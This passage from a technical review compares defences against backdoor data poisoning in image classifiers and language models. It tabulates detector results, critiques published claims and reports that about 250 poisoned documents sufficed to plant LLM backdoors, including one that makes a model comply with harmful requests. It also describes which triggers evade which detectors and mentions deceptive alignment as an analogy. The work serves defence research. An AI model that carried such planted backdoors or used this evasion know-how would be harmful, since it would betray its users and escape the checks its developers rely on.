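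All five detectors rely on assumptions about the attack. The three data filters make assumptions about where poisoned samples lie, Neural Cleanse about the size of the trigger, and STRIP about how strongly the trigger dominates the rest of the image. An attacker can break any of these assumptions, and clean data can satisfy them by accident. For example, two similar traffic signs led Neural Cleanse to flag a clean model.

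### Treating the backdoor as the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues treat the trigger as one feature among many and assume it is the strongest in the dataset. This assumption follows from what the attacker wants.

For a given feature, let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with that feature when exactly k other training samples contain it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the sample's training label. The strength of the feature is

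s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such sample. A working backdoor has a low g(0), because the trigger does nothing until the model has seen it, and a high g(p), where p is the number of poisoned samples. The strength must therefore be high somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would itself make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one.

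The detector measures these effects by training many models.

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For each training sample, fit a linear formula that predicts the output on it from which other samples the network was trained on.
3. Use the formulas' weights to search for a group of samples that strongly support one another's labels.
4. Repeat the search with different group sizes and starting points, and give high scores to samples that often appear in the results.
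5. Discard the 10% of samples with the highest scores and retrain.

If the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the linear formulas are accurate, the best possible group consists of exactly the samples with the trigger. But finding that group is NP-hard, and a commercial solver took several days on even a simplified version. The experiments used a faster local search, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

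The table shows how accurately the retrained CIFAR-10 models classified images with the trigger. Without a defence, the models classified 86% to 87% of ordinary images correctly, so a successful defence should come close to that. ISPL is an earlier filter that assumes poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
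|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 2, dirty-label | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | – | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3, dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4, dirty-label | 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | – | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5, clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 6, clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
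| 7, clean-label, simpler version | 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8, clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The paper defines the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set. By that definition, a clean-label rate of 10% would mean poisoning every image in the target class, so the clean-label rates may be shares of that class alone.

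The strongest-feature detector was the only one that worked against all eight attacks. ISPL did slightly better on the first six and didn't require training 100,000 models, but it left much of the last attack in place. Removing the samples that the strongest-feature detector scored highest also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption failed at first for the second attack. Half of the training set already contained enough poison for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so adding more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Even when the correct group of poisoned images was supplied, the strength estimates ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on 30% of the data rather than half raised this to 99.3%. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem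 because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one worked.

None of these eight tests used a natural-looking trigger like the hats. The detector also discards a tenth of the data even if nobody has poisoned it, so, like spectral signatures, it can clean a dataset but can't show that an attack took place.

### A game with a randomly chosen trigger

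*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who sees both the model and a suspicious input, as in STRIP. The attacker can change the model in any way, not just through its training data. The models come from a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
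2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger, x*. Here the trigger is one complete input, not a pattern that can appear in many.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from the distribution.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which pair it is.

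The random trigger makes defence possible. Suppose every function in the class outputs yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an f that outputs yes only on x*, and an f* that outputs yes only on some other random input. Whether given f with a random input or f* with x*, the defender would almost always see a function with one random "yes" input and a different random input on which it outputs no, and so could not distinguish the two cases.

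If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chances of winning depend on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class's functions can label in every possible combination. The best achievable probability of winning is 1 − dε, up to a constant factor on the dε term, and never less than one half.

The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function under test, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the label given by the function under test. The backdoor affects so few inputs that most samples contain none of them, so the new functions tend to predict the original label.

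For a VC dimension of d = 100 and an ε of one in 100,000, the proof uses samples of about 20,000 inputs and gives a winning probability of at least 98.5%. For the same guarantee, a class with a VC dimension of ten million would need an ε of one in ten billion and samples of two billion inputs. Large neural networks have high VC dimensions, so the theorem offers them little practical protection.

The general strategy can also take exponential time. It becomes efficient, at least when ε is small enough, if the class is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any of its functions to any desired accuracy from labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues also prove that a class can be easy to defend without being easy to learn, but their example is artificial and they don't know of a natural one.

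Decision trees show how defence can be easier than learning. If the inputs are uniformly distributed yes-or-no values, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf an input reaches. A leaf 20 levels down receives about one in a million inputs, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of inputs can reach that depth or lower. A backdoor that changes the tree's output on very few inputs usually needs a leaf that deep, so an input that reaches one is suspicious.

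If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in polynomial-size circuits noticeably better than by guessing. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Neural networks can represent any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient run-time detector, including STRIP, can work for every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular construction, though it might produce networks that are hard to interpret in a looser sense.

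They study the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively in training but not elsewhere. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour would not be chosen at random.

### What an attacker can do through data alone

These impossibility results for efficient defenders assume that the attacker chooses the model or the random numbers used in training, which an attacker who only poisons data cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning can meet their definition of undetectability, and cite the success of spectral signatures. This is a weak reason, because the spectral filter later missed many attacks, but there are better reasons for the doubt.

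*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) measures how vulnerable a learning problem is by its "memorization capacity" and identifies natural settings in which no backdoor poisoning attack can succeed. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether poisoned labels can teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers that a defender cannot learn. If the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, it has learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

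Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under a rule that was easy to learn, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. The attacked models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a rule that was hard to learn, both groups of models stayed at about 50%, the accuracy of guessing, although the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples.

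The proof covers dirty-label poisoning, but not poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised for a secret trigger. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. A defender who only suspects a backdoor usually has no labelled triggers, though trigger inversion can sometimes supply them. In another test, the backdoor activated only when a text contained every string in a chosen set. With examples found by inversion, the defender could reconstruct the rule for up to eight strings, but most attempts failed at ten.

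Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that poisoning which works must leave a statistical difference between the clean and poisoned data, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their polynomial-time test is provably better than guessing, though the proof allows for the improvement to be slight. In experiments, its error rates were close to those of a leading detector. On GTSRB, it missed 1.2 percentage points more of the poison than that detector but had a false positive rate 0.4 points lower. On CIFAR, both error rates were slightly lower.

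This need not contradict the theorem by Pichler and colleagues, which also covers poison that has no effect on the model. But Esfandiari and colleagues assume that the data source was once clean. A company that has collected data from the same supplier for years may be able to compare new data with earlier clean data, while someone who downloads a single dataset from a stranger has no clean version to use.

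## How the detectors compare on image classifiers

Most published scores for a detector come from the paper that introduced it, where the detector's developers also chose the attacks and settings. Tests that run several detectors on the same poisoned data are more informative. In these tests, spectral signatures, activation clustering and STRIP do well against triggers with a fixed pattern but miss many others. Newer methods score higher, although most of these tests come from teams presenting their own method.

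### Ten attacks on CIFAR-10

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, ran 13 detectors against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained a residual network on each poisoned dataset and kept only attacks that succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images. For the older detectors, they used the official code where it existed, with the settings recommended in the original papers.

Their own detector, randomized probability perturbation (RPP), looks for predictions that barely change under noise. After training a network on the suspect data, it adds random noise ε to three copies of each training image x. The image's score is the average over the three copies of

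max |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + ε)|, taken over all classes k,

where pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. A low score is suspicious, for much the same reason that low entropy is suspicious in STRIP. The threshold is the sixth lowest score among 100 clean images.

Each table cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, both as percentages. The BadNets attack here used a chessboard pattern instead of the usual corner patch.

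| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern (BadNets) | 93.1 / 5.6 | 97.8 / 2.8 | 98.5 / 10.3 | 100 / 19.3 | 99.4 / 4.5 | 98.5 / 5.9 |
| Blended picture | 91.8 / 4.9 | 96.4 / 5.7 | 84.4 / 15.6 | 77.1 / 20.1 | 97.9 / 5.1 | 98.8 / 6.1 |
| Trojan Attack trigger | 60.2 / 10.7 | 73.6 / 16.0 | 33.1 / 11.0 | 67.4 / 18.8 | 93.0 / 8.6 | 92.3 / 9.6 |
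| Sample-specific trigger (ISSBA) | 45.5 / 4.2 | 51.2 / 7.0 | 48.6 / 19.7 | 92.5 / 21.2 | 98.6 / 8.7 | 94.6 / 7.7 |
| Image warping (WaNet) | 59.6 / 8.8 | 23.1 / 10.6 | 13.3 / 29.9 | 84.2 / 19.9 | 95.6 / 7.3 | 93.7 / 6.5 |
| Patch meant to hide among clean representations | 85.9 / 6.7 | 91.7 / 6.6 | 88.8 / 19.6 | 80.7 / 30.0 | 92.0 / 10.1 | 92.2 / 6.0 |
| Blend meant to hide among clean representations | 83.6 / 8.2 | 88.0 / 9.3 | 87.6 / 20.5 | 79.9 / 22.4 | 86.7 / 9.6 | 89.0 / 10.4 |
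| Clean-label (SIG) | 61.0 / 20.1 | 78.9 / 10.4 | 94.3 / 22.1 | 98.8 / 32.3 | 87.2 / 10.4 | 98.5 / 3.2 |
| Clean-label (Sleeper Agent) | 61.3 / 5.1 | 45.6 / 17.9 | 22.6 / 16.1 | 45.1 / 8.5 | 69.0 / 9.5 | 95.0 / 16.2 |
| Clean-label (Narcissus) | 12.1 / 8.5 | 9.3 / 26.7 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 67.3 / 19.5 | 93.1 / 24.7 | 96.1 / 19.6 |
| Average | 65.4 / 8.3 | 65.6 / 11.3 | 57.1 / 16.6 | 79.3 / 21.2 | 91.3 / 9.9 | 94.9 / 9.1 |

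Spectral signatures and activation clustering have almost the same average, but they differ by more than 35 percentage points on warped images. STRIP did worse than chance on those images, flagging 29.9% of the clean samples and only 13.3% of the poisoned ones. SCALE-UP caught far more of the warped and sample-specific triggers than STRIP did, but on average it also flagged about a fifth of the clean data. TED, a 2024 method that tracks how a sample's representation changes from layer to layer, averaged 90.9% true positives and 9.9% false positives.

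The rows are harder to compare than the columns because Lin and colleagues don't state the poisoning rate for this table, and it probably varied. The spectral filter caught more of the SIG poison than of the sample-specific poison (61.0% against 45.5%), but it also flagged nearly five times as many clean samples. If it had discarded the same number of samples each time, catching more poison would have meant losing fewer clean samples. A low score in one row may therefore partly reflect a lower poisoning rate or a different setting, as well as a better-hidden trigger.

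### When some classes are rare

The classes in CIFAR-10 are all the same size, which is rare in real datasets. Lin and colleagues therefore shrank nine of the ten classes and had the attacker relabel images from these rare classes as the common one. The table gives true and false positive rates for the BadNets attack as the common class grows relative to the others.

| Size ratio | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | RPP |
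|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1 / 5.6 | 97.8 / 2.8 | 98.5 / 10.3 | 100 / 19.3 | 99.4 / 4.5 | 98.5 / 5.9 |
| 2 | 55.6 / 1.2 | 56.1 / 16.1 | 90.2 / 18.9 | 95.8 / 44.0 | 95.3 / 6.8 | 96.7 / 3.2 |
| 10 | 35.2 / 7.3 | 50.8 / 3.8 | 63.4 / 19.7 | 95.9 / 84.3 | 91.2 / 14.1 | 96.7 / 3.2 |
| 100 | 29.7 / 5.3 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 49.5 / 22.4 | 90.7 / 45.3 | 85.4 / 12.0 | 100 / 9.2 |
| 200 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 18.6 / 20.1 | 67.3 / 54.1 | 51.7 / 17.8 | 83.3 / 14.3 |

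RPP performed best on this attack, but at a ratio of 200 its average over all ten attacks was only 59%. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes naturally differ in size, it detected 75% to 87% of the poisoned images from six attacks and wrongly flagged 11% to 24% of the clean images.

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline of the older methods to their use of class-wide statistics, which become unreliable when a class has few samples. STRIP has a different problem, because clean images from rare classes can also have low entropy. But the experiment may also have changed the share of the target class that was poisoned. If the attacker always poisons 0.3% of the training set, a rate the paper uses in several other tests, the balanced data contains 150 poisoned images. Alongside 5,000 clean ones, they make up 2.9% of the target class. At a ratio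 of 200, the whole training set has only 5,225 images, so the attacker poisons about 16, or 0.3% of the target class. Spectral signatures and two-way clustering both perform poorly at such low rates even in balanced data.

The last row is also weak evidence of how well the spectral filter works as Tran and colleagues designed it, because their version always discards a fixed number of samples. In this test, the false positive rate rounds to 0.0%, so the filter discarded fewer than three of roughly 5,200 clean images and hardly removed anything.

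### What RPP guarantees

RPP has a theoretical limit on its false positive rate. If the 100 calibration images and a new clean image come from the same distribution, the new image has a 6/101 (5.9%) chance, averaged over possible calibration sets, of scoring at or below the sixth lowest calibration score. But in the balanced CIFAR-10 tests, the measured false positive rate was above 6% for seven of the ten attacks and reached 19.6%.

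This may be because RPP inspects the network's training images but is calibrated on images the network has not seen. A network is often more confident about images it has memorised, so noise may change its predictions less and give those images suspiciously low scores. In a separate check, Lin and colleagues drew both the calibration and test images from the same reserved set of clean images, and the reported rates stayed within the limit.

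The paper also claims to certify detection of any trigger above a certain size. Let ‖δ‖ be the length of the change that the trigger makes to the image's pixel values and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Let p be the probability that the network gives the target label to the triggered image, p̄ an upper limit on the probability that it gives that label to a noisy copy of the clean image, and ζ an upper bound on the triggered image's score. Detection is supposedly certain if

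‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice, the method uses the detection threshold as ζ.

The published proof appears to establish the converse of the theorem. It shows that noise must change the prediction for a small trigger by at least a certain amount, so a triggered image can score below the threshold only if its trigger is large enough. It doesn't show that every large trigger gives a low score. For example, a backdoor could respond to a large pattern but stop working under noise. The pattern can satisfy the inequality, but RPP misses it because the prediction changes a great deal. Using the threshold as an upper bound on the score assumes what the theorem is meant to prove.

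Even a sound version of the theorem would be of limited use to a defender, who would need to know the trigger to check its condition. The measured detection rates don't depend on the theorem, so this problem doesn't affect them.

### Comparing each sample with clean references

Ordinary variation within a class can hide the poison from a detector, as it did with the spectral filter. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to subtract this variation separately for each image, using 30 trusted images per class.

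1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the representations of all training images and trusted images.
2. For each training image, find the weighted average of the trusted representations from the same class that comes closest to its own representation. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
3. Subtract this average. What remains is the residual.
4. In each class, look for a group of residuals that share a shift in one direction.
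5. Flag the class if its shift is far longer than those of the other classes, judged by the median absolute deviation.
6. In a flagged class, discard the images whose residuals point unusually far in the shared direction, compared with the residuals of the trusted images.

A photograph of a bird at night, for example, might resemble a mixture of two dark trusted photographs, leaving a small residual. If the photograph also carried a trigger, no mixture of clean images could reproduce the trigger's effect, and other poisoned images should have similar residuals. Using the plain average of the trusted images instead of a separate mixture for each photograph lowered the mean true positive rate from 99.7% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.8% to 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

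Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, mostly with 1% or 5% of the training set poisoned. SCR's mean true positive rate was at least 99.7% on all three datasets, and its mean false positive rates were 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%, respectively. The best of eight competing methods averaged 86%, 69% and 87% true positives. On unpoisoned versions of the datasets, SCR flagged no class and discarded nothing, which the spectral filter can't do.

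SCR's low false positive rates hide a heavy loss in one class, because they are calculated over the whole training set, while SCR discards images only from the classes it flags. If it flags only the target class, 1.96% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 is about a fifth of that class. By the same calculation, it discards more than two-fifths of the target class in CIFAR-100 and nearly half in Tiny ImageNet. When Yang and colleagues switched off the step that selects classes, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images, which supports this reading.

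The damage after retraining was smaller than one would expect from these shares. Accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than after removing exactly the poisoned images, and the average attack success rate fell below 1% on every dataset.

These figures come from SCR's own developers, who left out attacks that succeeded on 80% of triggered images or fewer and assumed a single target label. The single-label assumption matters because several infected classes could make a long shift look normal, just as they can make a small mask look normal in Neural Cleanse. At thirty trusted images per class, SCR needs 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

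### The same detector in two studies

Confusion training appears in both papers, which gives a rough idea of how well such scores carry over from one paper to the other. The method mixes the suspect data with clean samples that have deliberately wrong labels. This makes the normal task hard to learn while the network can still learn the trigger, so the samples it continues to fit are suspect. Both teams ran it on CIFAR-10 with similar 18-layer residual networks.

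| Attack | Lin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.9 / 8.7 | 95.2 / 4.0 |
| Blended picture | 95.2 / 6.3 | 100 / 1.0 |
| Sample-specific trigger | 95.2 / 11.0 | 98.2 / 1.9 |
| Image warping | 92.6 / 9.5 | 96.8 / 3.2 |
| Clean-label (SIG) | 92.0 / 19.6 | 99.4 / 3.3 |
| Blend meant to hide among clean representations | 86.7 / 6.5 | 0.0 / 5.6 |

On five attacks, the two teams' true positive rates differ by less than eight percentage points. On the sixth, one team found most of the poison, while Yang and colleagues found none. Differences in poisoning rates, attack settings or how the teams ran the detector could explain this. Yang and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 98.6% for the same attack on CIFAR-100, so the method doesn't seem to fail on this attack in general.

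### How defence papers choose their tests

Abad and colleagues reviewed how 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 test their methods. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Most papers try between one and five attacks. The five most popular attacks and the five defences most often used for comparison all date from 2021 or earlier.

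Papers also measure different things. About 65% of the defences at artificial intelligence conferences and 80% of those at security conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report accuracy on clean data. Readers often can't tell whether a defence removed the backdoor or just made the model less accurate. Few papers report running time, and most don't discuss what happens when the defence runs on a clean model.

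The review is less clear about attackers who know the defence. Its introduction describes tests against them as almost non-existent, but by its count, such attackers were considered for 58% of the defences.

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defences themselves, including spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse and SCALE-UP. They used five attacks, four network designs and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), and poisoned 0.5% to 20% of the training data. Their comparison is more neutral than most because they weren't introducing a defence of their own.

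Spectral signatures usually preserved accuracy but didn't stop the attacks, and SCALE-UP had the same problem on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, Meta-Sift, which acts before training, was the only defence that worked across all four network designs. It kept the attack success rate at or below about 1% with accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%, while the other defences either left the backdoor working or destroyed the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an easier dataset, Meta-Sift stopped the Narcissus attack only by reducing accuracy to single digits.

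Defences that coped with difficult triggers did not always handle simple ones. In one set of results, BadNets, a simple attack, still succeeded 93.8% of the time against a method that clusters training data by compatibility. The researchers therefore recommend including easy attacks in every evaluation.

Clean-label attacks complicate comparisons further, because the attacker can poison only images of the target class. On CIFAR-100, each class makes up 1% of the training set, so a test that gives every attack the same poisoning rate would have to stay below 1% or leave out clean-label attacks.

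The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time, about an hour and a half each. This total excludes Neural Cleanse and UNICORN. The time required helps explain why papers test so few combinations, but not why so many papers choose the same ones.

### Detection after quantisation

Companies often quantise a model before using it, which means storing its weights as small integers to save memory and time. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested whether detectors still work afterwards. They planted a BadNets backdoor in one CIFAR-10 model and one GTSRB model by adding a white 3 × 3 pixel square to 10% of the training images. They ran five defences on the models at full precision, with 8-bit weights (INT8) and with simulated 4-bit weights (INT4).

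| Precision | Neural Cleanse | Activation clustering, STRIP, spectral signatures and fine-pruning | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Detected both backdoors | Detected neither | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| INT8 | Detected neither | Detected neither | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| INT4 | Detected only the GTSRB backdoor | Detected neither | 91.0% | 99.3% |

The five defences made two detections in ten tests at full precision, both by Neural Cleanse, and none at INT8. Pandey and Ye summarise this as INT8 reducing the detection rate of all five defences to 0%, but the rate for the other four was already 0%.

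The full-precision failures contradict many earlier results on BadNets, and the test set-up may explain why. In the published procedure, each defence received the model and a set of clean data. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for poisoned training samples, and a clean set contains none. STRIP likewise had no triggered inputs to flag. The researchers also had to adapt methods for classifying individual samples so that they could classify a whole model. Their version of STRIP flagged a model if more than 5% of held-out inputs had an entropy below the 5th percentile for clean inputs. By definition, about 5% of clean inputs fall below that threshold.

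Pandey and Ye instead suggest that standard settings may not suit every experiment. They cite BackdoorBench, a 2022 benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common conditions, as evidence that many defences struggle with even basic attacks without tuning. They may be right, but tuning cannot help a data filter when the data contains no poison.

In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger of size 215.6 for the target label, against a median of 282.1 for all labels. In the INT8 model, the recovered trigger had a size of exactly 27.9 for every label. Pandey and Ye believe that rounding the weights creates flat regions where gradient descent loses its direction. Ten identical values could also mean that the search received no gradient from the quantised model, so only the size penalty affected the result. In that case, the failure would come from the software,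 not from the backdoor's behaviour.

The INT4 result on CIFAR-10 is also hard to interpret, because accuracy on clean images fell from 90.8% to 52.7%, and few people would deploy a model that inaccurate. On GTSRB, where accuracy barely changed, Neural Cleanse still worked.

The study tested one attack on one network design, with one model per dataset and no clean models for comparison, so it can't give a general detection rate. Its advice to run Neural Cleanse on a full-precision model before quantising it is still sensible. Earlier work describes backdoors that stay inactive until someone quantises the model. Running Neural Cleanse before quantisation would miss these, so the quantised model also needs checking with a method that doesn't use gradients.

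### Tests on thousands of models

HTell, the detector in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, feeds random vectors directly into the last part of the network, which turns representations into predictions. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of representations that leads to the target label, so an unusually large share of the random vectors should produce a strong response for that label.

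Its developers tested it on more than 6,000 backdoored models and over 700 clean ones, covering 21 attacks and 14 network designs. They report a true positive rate of 99.03%, a false positive rate of 2.11% and an average time of 13 milliseconds per model. Neural Cleanse did far worse in the same paper and can take more than eight days to examine a model with 250 classes.

The collection is large enough to measure error rates properly, but nearly nine in ten of its models have backdoors, presumably a far higher share than in a public repository. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one in 20 of the models HTell flagged would have one. A defender could still use HTell to narrow the search, then run a slower method on the flagged models.

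The TrojAI programme is a useful check because it ran a competition instead of promoting one detector. Its final report was more favourable to trigger inversion than HTell's comparison was to Neural Cleanse, probably because many of HTell's attacks use triggers that no small patch can reproduce.

### Which rankings hold across studies

The most consistent finding is that STRIP is weak against warping and sample-specific triggers, which Guo and colleagues reported and Lin and colleagues later confirmed. Both teams also found that SCALE-UP handled these triggers better. The later result is stronger evidence because Guo and colleagues had developed SCALE-UP. Lin and colleagues also found that SCALE-UP has a high false positive rate, which would be a drawback in practice.

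Rankings among the data filters are less stable. SPECTRE easily beat the original spectral filter in its developers' tests, but did worse on all six attacks where Khaddaj and colleagues ran both. Even when Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the exact number of poisoned samples, it averaged only 86% true positives on CIFAR-10 and about 66% on each of the other two datasets.

Lin and colleagues found that activation clustering and spectral signatures tied on average, but Khaddaj and colleagues found that spectral signatures did better on all eight attacks. The two studies also disagree about clean-label poison. Lin and colleagues found that it was hard to detect with spectral signatures, especially in the Narcissus attack. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the method almost completely disabled two clean-label attacks but failed against most of the dirty-label ones.

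RPP, SCR and HTell each ranked first in the paper that introduced it. Results from another team's paper are better evidence because those researchers have no reason to favor the method, though they may have put less effort into tuning it, so its results could be too low. By this standard, IBD-PSC and TED look strong, with averages above 90% in the tests by Lin and colleagues, but both wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean samples. Neither team's tests compared RPP with SCR.

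Lin, Yang, Abad, Pandey and their colleagues all left out HDBSCAN and isolation forests, so we can't tell from their results how either method would rank on images. The 2021 malware test compared both with spectral signatures, but only on input features.

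## Detecting backdoors in language models

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A backdoor can make the model repeat a fixed sentence, switch languages, write insecure code or comply with a request it would normally refuse. The five detectors were mostly designed for classifiers, and text generation lacks several things they depend on.

### What changes when the output is text

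Neural Cleanse runs one search for every label. A text generator has no list of labels, and the number of possible responses multiplies with every added token, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT*. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ responses of ten tokens.

Searching for the trigger is also harder because gradient descent works poorly on text, and the same vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, too many to try. Some backdoors have no fixed string to find. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that need several triggers at once.

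Spectral signatures and activation clustering are hard to apply to pretraining text, the huge collection from which a language model first learns. Both filters examine one class at a time, because poisoned examples make up a larger share of the target class than of the whole dataset, but pretraining text has no classes. Clustering hundreds of billions of tokens as a whole is rarely practical. The defender would also have to pretrain the model twice, once on the suspect text to compute representations and again after filtering it.

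### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough to backdoor a model.

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, 72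 in all.

The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

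During fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a task, the number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

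Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, so a more complex backdoor may need more than 250 poisoned documents. The study didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models receive. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as the model continued training on clean text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a filter may not need to find every one. Removing 150 of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. If there had been 500, however, the filter would have had to remove 400 to leave the same number.

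### What 250 documents mean for a data filter

If 250 documents in a collection of 10 million are poisoned, the poisoning rate is 0.0025%. The sufficient condition for spectral signatures then requires the clean and poisoned means to be √(6/0.000025)σ, or about 490σ, apart.

The condition is stricter than necessary, and on CIFAR-10 the filter worked at about half the required distance. But even half of 490σ is a very large distance. Poisoned documents 10σ away from the clean ones would increase the variance in that direction by only 0.0025σ², an increase that ordinary differences in topic or language would easily hide.

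To group 250 poisoned documents in a collection of 10 million, HDBSCAN would need a minimum cluster size of 250 or less. That allows up to 40,000 clusters, and the defender would have to judge each one. An isolation forest with subsamples of 256 would include a poisoned document in fewer than one tree in 150, so masking would not be a problem. But the forest would detect the poisoned documents only if they looked stranger than nearly all the odd pages in a web collection. Even if the defender discarded only the most anomalous 0.1% of documents, at least 9,750 of the 10,000 discarded would be clean.

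Fine-tuning sets are smaller, which should make filtering easier. With 250 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, the required distance falls to 15.5σ. But these sets can contain far fewer poisoned examples, and few recent tests of data filters have used them.

One such test appears in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that complete code. For seven of the eight attacks, the fine-tuning data contained 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones. The other attack used 140 poisoned files. The poisoned files taught the model to suggest insecure code.

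Clustering the model's representations with k-means missed 67% to 91% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack, and spectral clustering missed 55% to 91%. Spectral clustering groups samples through a network of similarities and differs from spectral signatures, which the study didn't test. The study also didn't report how many clean files the two clustering methods flagged, so we can't tell whether they did better than chance. For example, flagging a third of all files at random would also miss about 67% of the poisoned ones.

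### Tracing a harmful completion back to its source

Searching is easier when the defender has an example of what the backdoor does. Gao, Quan and colleagues therefore built CodeTracer, which starts after a user has reported a harmful code completion.

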